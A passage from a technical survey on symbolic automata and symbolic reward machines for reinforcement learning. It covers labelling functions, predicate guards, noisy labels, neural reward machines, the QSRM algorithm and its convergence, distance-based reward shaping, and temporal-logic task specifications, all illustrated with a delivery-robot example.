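The language of M is the preimage of a regular language under h, a labelling function that maps observations to finitely many labels. An ordinary automaton that reads its input through h therefore accepts exactly the same trips as M. This also means that M cannot remember values, since an automaton that treats (9, 12) and (9, 13) alike cannot later tell which of them it read.

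D'Antoni's online guide to symbolic automata calls them "strictly more expressive" than deterministic finite automata. This is correct when comparing the languages directly, because a set of words over the real numbers is not a language over any finite alphabet. It is no longer correct if the classical automaton can read its input through a labelling function, as every reward machine does.

Some labelling functions can do more than guards, because a labelling function can be any program. For example, it could output a label whenever w is a whole number. No formula of linear arithmetic over the real numbers defines that set, because each such formula defines only a finite union of points and intervals of w. In the later definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the function also reads a whole step (s, a, s′), so it could report that the weight has just risen, which a guard on a single observation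 cannot do. An ordinary automaton over labels can be converted to an SFA only if, for each label, the algebra has a predicate that picks out the observations with that label.

### What the predicates improve

First, predicate labels remove the need to fix a list of labels in advance. If the robot's operator lowers the weight limit from 20 to 15 kg, only one number in the symbolic automaton's guards changes. In a reward machine with the labels "bay", "base" and "light", somebody has to edit the labelling function, and any other machine that still uses the old limit then needs a separate label. No finite list of labels could cover all future limits, because a labelling function with m possible outputs can express at most 2ᵐ conditions on an observation, one for each set of outputs, while w ≤ c is a different condition for every number c.

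Guards also make the automaton smaller. According to D'Antoni's guide, a deterministic automaton over the UTF-16 characters needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536 transitions out of each state. In a symbolic automaton, a state that checks for a digit needs two, one with the guard [48, 58) and one with its negation. Reward machines already get most of this reduction because their edges also carry formulas. A symbolic reward machine evaluates its formulas directly on the observation, so it does not need another program to produce the labels first.

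This matters most when someone analyses the machine. In the previous section, one designer limited the load to 20 kg and another allowed visits to the bay only with at least 25 kg. A solver found the contradiction because no number is both at most 20 and at least 25. Now replace the comparisons with the labels "light" and "heavy". The transition into the bay gets the guard

$$\text{bay} \wedge \text{light} \wedge (\neg\text{bay} \vee \text{heavy}),$$

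which the letter {bay, light, heavy} satisfies. The emptiness check then reports that the requirements are compatible, and as proof it offers the word {bay, light, heavy}, {base, light}. No robot can produce this word.

A designer can repair this by adding the rule that "light" and "heavy" never hold together. The designer also needs rules for "bay" and "base", and for any two weight limits, since a load under 15 kg is also under 20 kg. All of these rules must be written and kept consistent with the labelling function's code. With predicates, the rules follow from arithmetic. A solver can also use the predicates to compare versions of a task, for instance to prove that every trip meeting the 15 kg limit also meets the 20 kg limit.

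Impossible combinations also make propositional machines larger. Parac and colleagues give a reward machine for visiting four places, A, B, C and D, in order. It has four paths to its accepting state because A might lie in the same grid cell as B, and C in the same one as D. If the guards were conditions on coordinates, and the four places had different coordinates, a program could delete the transitions for "A and B" and "C and D", leaving a single path. Fisman and colleagues call an automaton feasible if all its guards are satisfiable, and point out that unsatisfiable transitions make an automaton bigger and harder to read.

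Satisfiability checks exclude impossible letters but not impossible sequences of letters. Parac and colleagues discuss a version of the coffee task in which the robot can reach the office only after passing the coffee machine. Their learning method would produce a machine that checks for the office and ignores the coffee, because no trip in this environment distinguishes it from a machine that checks for both. Predicates on coordinates would not help, because each guard tests a single position, and the map determines which positions the robot must pass through first.

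### How many minterms there can be

A set of k predicates has at most 2ᵏ minterms, and exactly that many if the predicates are independent. If an observation has 20 components and the automaton compares each with one threshold, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minterms. Translating a four-state automaton of this kind into a classical one would give a transition table with more than four million entries.

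Twenty thresholds on one component are harmless by comparison. They cut the number line into 21 pieces, so only 21 of the 1,048,576 combinations are satisfiable. In general, if the guards compare component i with tᵢ different thresholds, there are

$$(t_1+1)(t_2+1)\cdots(t_d+1)$$

cells. The robot has two thresholds on x and one on w, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. Diagonal guards such as 2x + w ≤ 30 do not change the picture much, because k lines divide a plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 regions, or 211 for k = 20. The explosion comes mainly from observations with many components.

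Most algorithms on SFAs never build the full list of cells. Intersection and minimisation combine guards only in pairs, and determinisation combines only the guards on transitions leaving the current set of states. Three such guards give at most eight combinations to check, however many guards the rest of the automaton has.

When a program does need all the cells, it can add the predicates one by one, starting with the whole alphabet as a single cell. For each new predicate φ and each existing cell μ, it uses the solver to check whether μ ∧ φ and μ ∧ ¬φ are satisfiable, and keeps only the satisfiable parts as new cells. For 20 thresholds on one component, this takes 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 calls to the solver, compared with 1,048,576 if the program checks every combination. If the predicates are independent, every part is satisfiable, so the number of cells still doubles with each predicate.

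### Does the labelling function disappear?

Krug and Neider introduced symbolic reward machines to do without a labelling function. This works for the delivery robot, because the environment returns (x, w) and the guards define the bay, the base and the weight limit. The designer still has to know that the first component is a position in metres and that the bay begins at 8, but now writes this knowledge in the guards, where a solver can use it, instead of in separate code.

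Predicate labels work well when each component of the observation has a known meaning. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) illustrates this with two environments in which an agent moves on a grid containing several items. In the first, the agent observes its coordinates, so a formula such as 2 ≤ x < 3 ∧ 1 ≤ y < 2 can describe an item's location. In the second, it observes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. Comparing a few pixels might be enough for such a simple picture. With a real camera, the light and the viewing angle change every pixel, so people train a classifier instead.

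Formally, a classifier can still be a guard. If c(o) is the probability it assigns to "holding the box" for the image o, then c(o) ≥ 0.5 is true or false of every image, and a program can run the automaton as before. Analysing the automaton becomes much harder, because the solver has to search among all arrays of 12,288 numbers, most of which no camera would produce. It may find an array that the classifier assigns to both the bay and the base, in which case the transition cannot be deleted, even though these places are six metres apart.

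The classifier can also run first and pass its outputs to the automaton as letters. The guards are then simple comparisons again, and the classifier acts as a labelling function. Either way, the automaton depends on a trained component that makes mistakes.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

A single wrong label can put an automaton in the wrong state, and it stays wrong until some later letter happens to correct it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study agents that know the reward machine but never observe the true labels while acting. The machine's true state is then hidden from the agent, which has to estimate it with the help of an imperfect classifier. They compare three ways of doing so:

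- **Naive.** The agent treats the classifier's answers as true and runs the machine on them.
- **Independent belief updating.** The agent keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it after every step, as if each answer were fresh evidence.
- **Temporal dependency modelling.** A neural network estimates the machine state directly from the whole history of observations and actions.

An SFA with guards such as c(o) ≥ 0.5 uses the naive method. In one example, a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. It assigns one pyrite cell a 0.6 probability of containing gold. The naive method treats this as certain, and the trained agent often digs there and then goes straight to the depot.

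Keeping probabilities can also fail. Suppose the robot digs in a cell that it believes has a 0.3 probability of containing gold. Independent belief updating raises the probability that the robot has gold to 0.3 after one attempt, 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k. But digging in the same cell again provides no new evidence, because either all of its contents are gold or none are. The trained agent learned to dig repeatedly in one place. In a simulated kitchen, an agent using the same method often stayed in the entrance hall, where it could not see the kitchen, while its estimated probability that somebody had already done the chores kept rising.

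The third method performed almost as well as an agent with access to the true labels in all four environments. The other two each failed completely in one of the environments where the agent could see only part of its surroundings. A recurrent neural network that did not use the reward machine made little progress in any of them. But the third method needs more preparation. In each of the three larger environments, Li and colleagues trained its estimator on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine states, and the estimator works only for the machine it was trained on.

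Parac and colleagues go further and learn the reward machine itself from unreliable labels. Their agent has one sensor per proposition, with known error rates, and uses Bayes' rule to turn each detection into a probability. Even a good sensor provides weak evidence of a rare event. Two of the 108 cells in their office grid contain a coffee machine. If the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not a cell has one, a detection is correct with a probability of only about 0.65, because the other 106 cells produce false alarms.

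To learn the machine, the program draws several possible label sequences from these probabilities. It then searches for a small machine that explains most of them, and may ignore a sequence if explaining it would make the machine too complicated. The agent uses its probabilities for the machine's states to choose actions. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person supervises it.

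In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event the task requires can make mistakes, and it is correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. The method solved the coffee task at all three levels and did about as well as a handcrafted machine, though it took longer. It also solved three tasks with continuous observations, in which the agent must touch moving balls in a given colour order. An older method that assumes perfect labels solved the office tasks without noise but did much worse with noise.

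Other tests show the limits of the approach. When all sensors were 80% accurate, agents could still learn to visit three places in order. Performance began to fall at four places and collapsed at five, because error-free label sequences become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. Learning was also sensitive to the value of a fixed threshold. When detections were right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked, but 0.9 rejected every detection and made learning impossible.

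Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The average F1 score, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. The learned machine was only slightly worse than the handcrafted one, but neither led to an optimal policy, so a correct machine isn't enough if its labels are poor. Their update rule treats repeated detections as independent. If the robot stays in the cell with the coffee detection for two more steps, the probability rises from 0.65 to 0.96 without any new information. They report that this had little effect in their experiments.

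### Learning the labels from rewards

Training a classifier in the usual way requires many images that people have labelled. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, train it from the agent's rewards instead. They assume that the machine is known and that nobody has told the agent what its symbols look like. A neural network, the grounder, reads the environment state s_t, such as an image, and outputs a vector p_t with one probability for each symbol. The machine then runs on probabilities:

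$$q_t=\sum_i p_t[i]\;q_{t-1}M_i, \qquad r_t=q_tR.$$

Here q_t contains the probability of each machine state, M_i describes the transitions on symbol i, and R describes the rewards. In the coffee automaton, if the machine is in *empty* and the grounder gives "coffee" a probability of 0.7, the new probabilities are 0.3 for *empty* and 0.7 for *carrying*. Every step is differentiable, so a training program can compare the predicted rewards with the actual ones and adjust the grounder to reduce the error. Li and colleagues note the similarity to independent belief updating. If the grounder gave "coffee" the same probability for a second image, the probability of *carrying* would rise to 0.91, even if the robot had not moved.

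Rewards do not always determine the labels. *Visual Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the method, uses a task in which the agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem in any order and then go to a door, while avoiding lava. The grounder was trained on 32 of 40 episodes, each with 30 images and a reward for every image. It learned to classify whole episodes correctly, while a standard neural network reached only 40%, but it could not reliably tell the pickaxe from the gem. Because the agent can collect them in either order, swapping their labels changes no reward, so more episodes of the same task would not help.

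In the 2024 paper, Umili and colleagues call such an alternative labelling a reasoning shortcut, and they call it unremovable if it remains even when the data contain every possible observation. In one of their tasks, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order. If the reward depends only on how many of the three it has visited, all 3! = 6 ways of assigning the names fit the rewards equally well. Their algorithm finds every unremovable shortcut of a given task, and it runs about a thousand times faster than earlier techniques. Before training starts, a designer can therefore check which labels can be learned from the rewards.

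A shortcut does no harm in the task that produced it, but if somebody reuses the grounder for "take the gem and leave the pickaxe", the machine may reward the wrong item. The new task also supplies the missing information, because its rewards depend on which item is which. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) trains one grounder across many tasks with the same neural reward machines. Most earlier work on agents that follow many different instructions assumed that the labels were known. The paper drops this assumption and reports that the approach also eases a known weakness of neural reward machines, which learn poorly when rewards are rare.

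Dewidar and Umili remove the other assumption and learn the machine together with the grounder. The matrices M_i and R start out unknown, and a temperature setting pushes their entries towards 0 or 1 so that the result resembles an ordinary automaton. In both the coordinate and the image environment, the method generally earned more reward than recurrent networks. Its advantage was largest in tasks with items to avoid, perhaps because each violation brings an immediate penalty. Whether the machine was allowed 5 or 30 states made little difference. In every test the program was given the true number of symbols, five, an assumption Dewidar and Umili call unrealistic for many real problems.

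They describe the learned automata as far more explainable than recurrent networks. That is true of the structure, but the symbols have no names. Renumbering the five symbols and reordering the matrices to match changes no prediction, so the same machine has 5! = 120 equally good versions. To find out what "symbol 3" stands for, a person has to look at the images the grounder maps to it. When the input is coordinates, the grounder divides infinitely many positions into a few cells, as the function h does in the reduction. But it provides no formula for the cells' boundaries, so it is of little use to a solver.

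In an October 2026 article, Parac and colleagues still list learning the machine and the labelling function together as a key direction for future work. Dewidar and Umili's experiments suggest that learning both together is possible in small grids with five symbols.

### What a proof about the automaton covers

Suppose a solver proves that the Task A automaton rejects every word with w > 20 at some step. The proof covers all sequences of readings, tested or not, but it does not cover the real load if the scale is wrong. If the scale can be wrong by at most 0.5 kg, the designer can change the limit in the guards to w ≤ 19.5, and the proof then guarantees a real load of at most 20 kg. Another benefit of guards over measured quantities is therefore that the designer can include a known measurement error as a margin in the formula.

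Classifiers rarely come with such a bound. Their developers usually know an average error rate on test images, and a proof about the automaton covers only the labels that the classifier outputs. Even the average can mislead, because training changes which situations the agent gets into. In another of Li and colleagues' environments, an agent drives along a road to fetch a package and is penalized for running red lights. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it enters the junction in reverse. The agent that used the naive method often drove through red lights backwards to save time. A proof that its reward machine registers every "red light" label would have been correct but would not have prevented this.

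## How do symbolic reward machines reward an agent directly from its observations?

A symbolic reward machine (SRM) is a symbolic automaton that outputs a reward on every transition. After each action, it reads the new observation, takes the transition whose guard formula the observation satisfies, and outputs that transition's reward. An agent can learn from an SRM with a modified form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, exactly as well as it would from a reward machine with correct labels. To learn faster, an algorithm has to do more with the formulas than check whether they are true. For instance, it could use them to measure how far the robot is from the loading bay.

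### The definition

Krug and Neider define an SRM as a tuple C = (L, Q, q₀, δ, σ).

- L is a logic with a set Ψ of formulas. The formulas are true or false of each element of S, the environment's set of states.
- Q is a finite set of machine states, and q₀ is the starting state.
- δ is a set of transitions (p, φ, q), where the formula φ is the guard.
- σ gives a number σ(p, φ), the reward for leaving the machine state p through the guard φ.

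Symbolic reward machines are defined for an agent that observes the environment's whole state, so a state s is also an observation. Their guards are formulas of linear real arithmetic, but other logics should also work if a program can decide whether a formula is satisfiable and whether it is valid. The machines can use real-valued observations. The numeric reward machines in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) allow only discrete numbers with finite bounds, because the method translates each machine into an ordinary reward machine with separate states for different values.

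An SRM has no final states, since the environment decides when an episode ends. It has finitely many guards, each with one fixed reward in each machine state, so it can output only finitely many different rewards. This means it can't reward the robot in proportion to the weight in kilograms, though a designer could approximate this with guards for 0 to 5 kg, 5 to 10 kg and so on. The general reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this restriction because they output functions instead of numbers. An SRM's guards can test the action only if the observation records it.

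On a sequence of environment states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the machine starts in q₀ and reads s₁ to sₙ, outputting one reward for each. It never reads s₀, so if the delivery robot starts an episode inside the loading bay and immediately drives away, the machine has no record that the robot was there. The designer has to start the robot elsewhere or choose a different starting state for the machine.

### Overlapping guards and ambiguous rewards

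Krug and Neider require an SRM to be complete and deterministic. Their formal condition for determinism is that if two transitions (p, φ, q) and (p, φ′, q′) lead to different states, then φ ∧ φ′ is unsatisfiable.

This condition allows two transitions to the same state to have overlapping guards. The overlap does not change which words an automaton accepts, but in a reward machine the two transitions may have different rewards.

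Suppose a designer gives the robot 1 for returning to the base and 5 for stopping in its last metre. There are two transitions from *to base* to *done*, one with the guard x ≤ 2 ∧ w ≤ 20 and reward 1, the other with the guard x ≤ 1 ∧ w ≤ 20 and reward 5. The observation (0.5, 12) satisfies both guards. The definition of a run says that the reward is σ(p, φ) for a satisfied guard φ on a transition to the next state, which could be 1 or 5. The proof that the learning algorithm converges uses a different formula,

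$$R_2\big((s,p),a,(s',q)\big)=\sum_{\varphi\in\Psi}[\,s'\models\varphi\,]\cdot\sigma(p,\varphi),$$

where the bracket is 1 if s′ satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. It adds the two rewards and gives 6. Even if both guards had a reward of 1, the run would give 1 and the sum would give 2.

The fix is to forbid overlaps between any two different transitions that leave the same state. Krug and Neider describe determinism this way informally, and their algorithm for learning SRMs with given formulas enforces it, so the gap is probably a slip in the formal definition. In the example, the designer can change the first guard to 1 < x ≤ 2 ∧ w ≤ 20.

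### Task A as a symbolic reward machine

In Task A, the robot must reach the bay and later the base, with w ≤ 20 at every step. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it completes the task, and the episode ends at that moment.

| State | Guard | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *to bay* (start) | x < 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 | 0 | *to bay* |
| | x ≥ 8 ∧ w ≤ 20 | 0 | *to base* |
| | w > 20 | 0 | *failed* |
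| *to base* | x > 2 ∧ w ≤ 20 | 0 | *to base* |
| | x ≤ 2 ∧ w ≤ 20 | 1 | *done* |
| | w > 20 | 0 | *failed* |
| *done* | ⊤ | 0 | *done* |
| *failed* | ⊤ | 0 | *failed* |

No two transitions from the same state share a target, so the reward is never ambiguous. On the trip (1, 0), (5, 0), (9, 12), (6, 12), (1, 12), the machine skips the first observation and outputs 0, 0, 0, 1. If the robot had picked up 25 kg at the bay, all four rewards would be 0.

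The automaton for Task A also checked the weight after the robot's return. A reward machine can't do this as simply, because by then it has already output the reward. If the episode continued, the designer could subtract 1 for a later overload, but discounting makes a later penalty smaller than an earlier reward of the same size. The robot would still get a positive total reward from a trip that breaks the rule. Ending the episode when the robot reaches the base avoids this problem.

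The states *done* and *failed* now output the same rewards forever, so the designer could merge them. In the original automaton they had to stay separate because only *done* was final.

### The learning algorithm

Q-learning keeps a table that estimates, for every pair of an environment state and an action, the discounted reward if the agent takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. Krug and Neider's version for SRMs, called QSRM, keeps a separate table q_u for each machine state u, because the same step can be worth more after the robot has visited the bay than before.

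1. Set every table entry to 1. At the start of each episode, put the environment in its initial state s and the machine in u = q₀.
2. Choose an action a. This is usually the action with the largest entry q_u(s, a), but with a small probability ε it is a random one, so that the agent keeps exploring.
3. Carry out a and receive the next environment state s′.
4. For every machine state v, including those the machine is not in, compute the reward r and the next state v′ that the machine would produce on reading s′ in v. Then update the entry for v with

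$$q_v(s,a)\leftarrow q_v(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}q_{v'}(s',a')-q_v(s,a)\Big).$$

5. Move the actual machine from u to its next state and continue from s′ until the episode ends.

Here α is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves an entry, and γ is the discount factor.

For the delivery robot, suppose that x and w are whole numbers, so that the tables are finite. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the robot's first step takes it from (3, 12) to (2, 12). This single step changes four entries, all for the same position and action:

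| Table | Reward | Next machine state | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| *to bay* | 0 | *to bay* | 0.95 |
| *to base* | 1 | *done* | 1.45 |
| *done* | 0 | *done* | 0.95 |
| *failed* | 0 | *failed* | 0.95 |

The robot gets no reward because it has not been to the bay yet, but it still learns that the same step will be valuable once it has. The updates are valid because the machine does not affect how the robot moves, so s′ would have been the same in any machine state.

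The correct entry for *to base* is 1, since the robot earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. The estimate of 1.45 is too high because the table for *done* still contains ones. The robot never acts in *done*, but steps taken in other machine states also update that table, so its entries gradually fall to 0.

QSRM takes the same input from the environment as ordinary Q-learning, without a labelling function. But it must be given the machine, and Krug and Neider acknowledge that this gives the agent access to the reward function, which the standard setting doesn't allow. They also propose LSRM, which learns the machine during training.

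### Why the tables converge

Krug and Neider prove that QSRM converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. Rewards must be bounded, which always holds for an SRM because it has finitely many rewards. The agent must try every action in every environment state infinitely often. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the estimates can move as far as necessary, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that random fluctuations die out.

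The proof uses the same product of environment and machine as for ordinary reward machines, with the test s′ ⊨ φ in place of a label. Rewards in the product are Markovian, so Q-learning converges there. The tables q_u together form one large table for the product, and QSRM fills it in with ordinary Q-learning updates, several at a time. QSRM also needs less exploration, because each visit to an environment state updates its combinations with every machine state. Ordinary Q-learning on the product would have to visit each combination separately.

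The argument needs finitely many environment states. For continuous environments, Krug and Neider replace each table with a neural network and call the result DQSRM. The theorem does not cover it, because training then combines three features that together can make the estimates diverge, a combination known as the deadly triad:

- **Function approximation.** Adjusting a network for one observation also changes its estimates for others.
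- **Bootstrapping.** Each update uses other estimates as part of its target, so errors can feed on themselves.
- **Off-policy training.** The agent learns about the best policy from steps that it took under a different one.

Krug and Neider write that DQSRM does not converge to an optimal policy. Strictly, the deadly triad only removes the guarantee of convergence, so a particular run may still end with a very good policy.

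### The experiments

Krug and Neider tested the algorithms on the discrete and continuous versions of the office grid. In one task, the robot must visit the left inner office, then the right inner office, and then return to its starting position, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. In the other, it must visit the upper right, upper left and lower right corners, in that order.

They also modified Mountain Car, a standard environment in which a car in a valley has to climb a hill. Their version has a peak on each side, and each action lasts four time steps. The car must climb the right peak, return to the middle with velocity near zero, and then climb the left peak. The guard for returning to the middle combines two components of one observation, position and velocity.

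They paused training every 5,000 steps for the algorithms with tables and every 10,000 for those with networks, and ran the current policy 20 times without random exploration, for at most 500 steps each. They averaged the last ten of these results and scaled them so that the highest achievable reward is 1. In the office task with rewards of 1, 2 and 10, a policy that always visits both inner offices but never returns would score 3/13, or about 0.23. The measure depends on the rewards collected, so it does not favour a short route over a long one if both fit within the 500 steps.

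In the discrete office, QSRM scored 1 on both tasks, and so did QRM, the corresponding algorithm for ordinary reward machines with labels. Q-learning without a machine did badly because it has no information about which places the robot has already visited. In the continuous environments, DQSRM and its label-based counterpart scored well but not optimally.

The baseline for the continuous environments was a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning, that received the last 100 states as input. Krug and Neider say that 100 states should have been enough to cover all the required steps, yet the network performed worse than the methods that used machines. A longer history makes the network harder to train, and a designer can't know in advance how long the history needs to be. The machine replaces these 100 states with a single machine state.

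### What the match with labels means

With the same random seeds, the symbolic and label-based algorithms produced identical scores, as Krug and Neider had predicted. Their argument uses the same reduction to a finite alphabet as before, replacing each guard with a label and adding a labelling function that computes exactly these labels. Both algorithms then choose the same actions and make the same updates.

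The match is a check that the implementation is correct, and it confirms that an agent loses nothing when guards replace correct labels. It can't show that predicates help an agent learn, since the two algorithms do the same calculations. The experiments also didn't measure how much work is saved by doing without a labelling function.

The comparison with the baselines does not isolate the effect of the predicates either. Unlike Q-learning, QSRM knows the machine state and updates every table at every step. The experiments did not include an agent that knew the machine state but made only one update per step, which would have shown how much each difference contributes.

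### Rewards for getting closer to a guard

A formula such as x ≥ 8 contains more information than a label such as "bay", because a program can calculate how far an observation is from satisfying the formula. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2023) used this distance to speed up learning.

The basic reward is a fixed number d_max when the automaton first reaches an accepting state, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore receives d_max in an episode if it completes the task and nothing if it fails, so the expected total reward is d_max times the probability of success. A policy that maximises the expected reward therefore also maximises the probability of success. However, an agent may explore for a long time before it receives any reward.

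They therefore estimate the remaining distance Φ(s, q) from every pair of an environment state and an automaton state. The estimate is the distance from s to the nearest observation that satisfies the next guard, plus the distances between the regions that the later guards describe. For the latter they use the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other region. Between the bay (8 ≤ x ≤ 10) and the base (0 ≤ x ≤ 2), it is 8 metres. A robot at x = 5 that still has to visit the bay has Φ = 3 + 8 = 11. At each step, the agent receives the additional reward

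$$\Phi(s,q)-\Phi(s',q').$$

The robot gets a reward of 1 for moving from x = 5 to x = 6 and a reward of −1 for moving back, so it gains nothing by driving back and forth.

Balakrishnan and colleagues state that this addition leaves the best achievable probability of success unchanged, citing a theorem on rewards of this form. But the theorem holds only under a condition on how episodes end. The added rewards in an episode sum to Φ at the start minus Φ at the end. Successful episodes end with Φ = 0, but an episode that runs out of time can end with any value. An agent that fails near the goal therefore gets more reward than one that fails far away.

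Suppose success earns 10. One policy succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise ends with Φ = 11. Another succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise ends with Φ = 1. Ignoring the starting value, which is the same for both, the first policy earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 11 = −0.5 on average and the second earns 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, so the agent would learn the less reliable policy. Counting Φ as 0 at the end of every episode, successful or not, prevents this.

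The method still worked well in experiments, which used tabular learning on grids where the agent sometimes slips in a neighbouring direction. In the hardest task, the agent had to visit three corner regions of a 25 by 25 grid in order. It learned nothing useful in 50,000 training iterations with the basic reward alone, or with an older method by Lavaei and colleagues, whose additional rewards depend only on the automaton's state and so give no guidance until the agent enters the next region. With the distances, it found successful routes relatively quickly. This is direct evidence that predicates can improve learning when the algorithm uses their content.

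In another task, the agent could reach its goal by two routes, and walls made one much easier. The older method did poorly because it preferred the route with fewer automaton transitions, which was the harder one. Rewards based on the distances worked much better, though the basic reward also did well. Balakrishnan and colleagues calculate the distances from the guards alone, without accounting for walls, and leave guarantees for continuous environments to future work.

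### Writing the task as a temporal formula

Drawing an automaton by hand is tedious for complicated tasks. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, let the designer write a formula and generate the automaton from it. Their language is a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences in which the basic statements can be first-order formulas about numbers and other data. In it, Task A is

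$$G(w\le 20)\wedge F\big(x\ge 8\wedge F(x\le 2)\big).$$

A single condition can also mix types of data. One of their examples requires a warehouse robot to be within a distance r of an object whose identifier is "H123" and whose weight is below 10.

The translation replaces each basic statement with a proposition. Task A becomes G p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃), and an existing tool turns this into an ordinary finite automaton. During training, an SMT solver determines at each step which propositions are true of the current observation. Olivieri and colleagues describe the solver as an extremely general labelling function. The comparisons in Task A can be checked without a solver at this stage, but a solver is useful if the statements contain quantifiers, such as "for every y there is a z".

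As with the labels "light" and "heavy" in the previous section, the generated automaton does not record that p₂ and p₃ exclude each other, so anyone analysing it must first restore the arithmetic conditions that p₂ and p₃ stand for.

The translation works only if each basic statement concerns a single step. The full logic also has lookahead terms, which refer to a variable's value at the next step and can make satisfiability undecidable. Olivieri and colleagues exclude these terms and argue that they are neither natural nor beneficial for specifying rewards. Task C is a counterexample because it requires that the weight never rise, which means comparing each weight with the next one. This is a plausible requirement for a robot that should only unload.

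#### Learning from failed attempts

The resulting reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so Olivieri and colleagues face the same shortage of rewards as Balakrishnan and colleagues. They address this with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. Suppose the robot visits the bay but turns around at x = 4 on the way back. The algorithm stores a copy of this trip with x = 4 as the goal. The neural network receives the goal as part of its input, so what it learns about reaching x = 4 can help it reach x = 2.

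Formulas make this easier because their constants are visible, whereas a labelling function usually hides them in its code. A designer can mark the constants in a formula that define the goal, and the algorithm can then vary them.

They combine hindsight with counterfactual experiences, which use the same idea as updating every table in QSRM. For each recorded trip, the program makes one copy per automaton state and recalculates the rewards as if the automaton had been in that state. It then adds a hindsight version of each copy, so an automaton with four states gives eight artificial trips for every real one.

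Most of their evidence comes from a simulated car park, where the agent controls a car's throttle and steering.

| Task | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| *task_1* | pass a checkpoint, then reach a position |
| *task_2* | pass two checkpoints in either order, then reach a position |
| *parking_1* | pass a checkpoint, then park in a given spot at the right angle |
| *parking_2* | pass two checkpoints in either order, then park as in *parking_1* |

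The guards for the checkpoints describe circles, such as (x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03², so they need non-linear arithmetic. The condition for being parked is

$$|x-0.18|+0.2\,|y-0.14|+0.02\,|\alpha|+0.02\,|\beta-1|<0.0144,$$

where α and β are the sine and cosine of the car's angle. Because this is a formula, anyone can work out what it accepts. If the position is exactly right, the two angle terms may use up the whole tolerance, so the car counts as parked even when it points 33 degrees away from the correct direction. Such a generous tolerance would be much harder to notice in a trained classifier.

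They compared four versions of DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions, in 20 runs per task: without artificial experience, with counterfactual experience, with hindsight, and with both. The plain version did poorly on most tasks and failed completely on the hardest ones. Counterfactual experience alone matched the best methods on *task_1* and *task_2* but did worse on *parking_1*, where the goal is hard to find by chance. Hindsight alone gave mixed results. The combination was the best or close to the best on every task, and the only version that learned *parking_2*. They also allowed longer episodes for that task and raised the number of stored steps in each network update from 256 to 1,024, because the algorithms did not learn a meaningful policy otherwise.

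The advantage was smaller in a second environment, where a two-jointed robotic arm must move its hand through a sequence of positions. No version clearly had the highest success rate across the three tasks, though the combination learned faster on two of them. All four versions used automata generated from the same formulas, so the experiments compare ways of reusing experience, not formulas with labels.

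### Guards that can read the whole history

The name "symbolic reward machine" is older than Krug and Neider's definition. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) uses it for machines whose guards and rewards are functions of the trajectory, the sequence of all states and actions so far. If no guard is true, the machine stays where it is and outputs a constant such as 0.

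These machines avoid the memory limits of symbolic automata because their guards can read earlier observations in the trajectory. For Task C, a guard can compare the last weight with the one before it. For Task B, it can look up the weight at the robot's first step in the bay. Krug and Neider object that such guards are more powerful than necessary, since a suitable reward function of the whole trajectory would make the machine's states redundant.

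This power requires the product to contain the full trajectory, so its number of states grows with every step, as it did for rewards defined on whole histories. Solvers also lose their guarantees. Zhou and Li note that their machines keep the decidability of symbolic transducers, which are symbolic automata with outputs, only under stricter conditions.

Zhou and Li's main example is a grid world in which the agent must find a hidden key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object. An agent trained with an ordinary reward machine and handcrafted rewards for these events learned nothing in 5 million steps. Zhou and Li then added terms that count events, such as the number of times the agent has opened a door before finding the key. With the same rewards, the agent began to succeed, and it did better still after they changed two of the rewards by hand.

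Since good values are hard to guess, they let the designer leave numbers in the machine blank and state constraints on them, for example that two rewards must sum to at most 0. Such a constraint can prevent an agent from profiting by repeatedly opening and closing a door. The algorithm fills in the blanks from expert demonstrations:

1. A neural network learns a reward function that distinguishes the expert's trajectories from the agent's.
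2. A second network proposes values for the blanks, and training moves it towards values for which the machine's rewards resemble those of the first network.
3. The agent trains on the machine with the most likely values, and the process repeats.

In three grid worlds, with ten demonstrations per task, this produced better agents in fewer steps than the environment's own reward. Agents trained with two standard methods that learn a reward function from demonstrations without a machine earned almost no reward in any of them. A single demonstration was also enough for good performance. Machines completed in small environments sped up training in larger ones, in one case from a two-room maze to a nine-room one.

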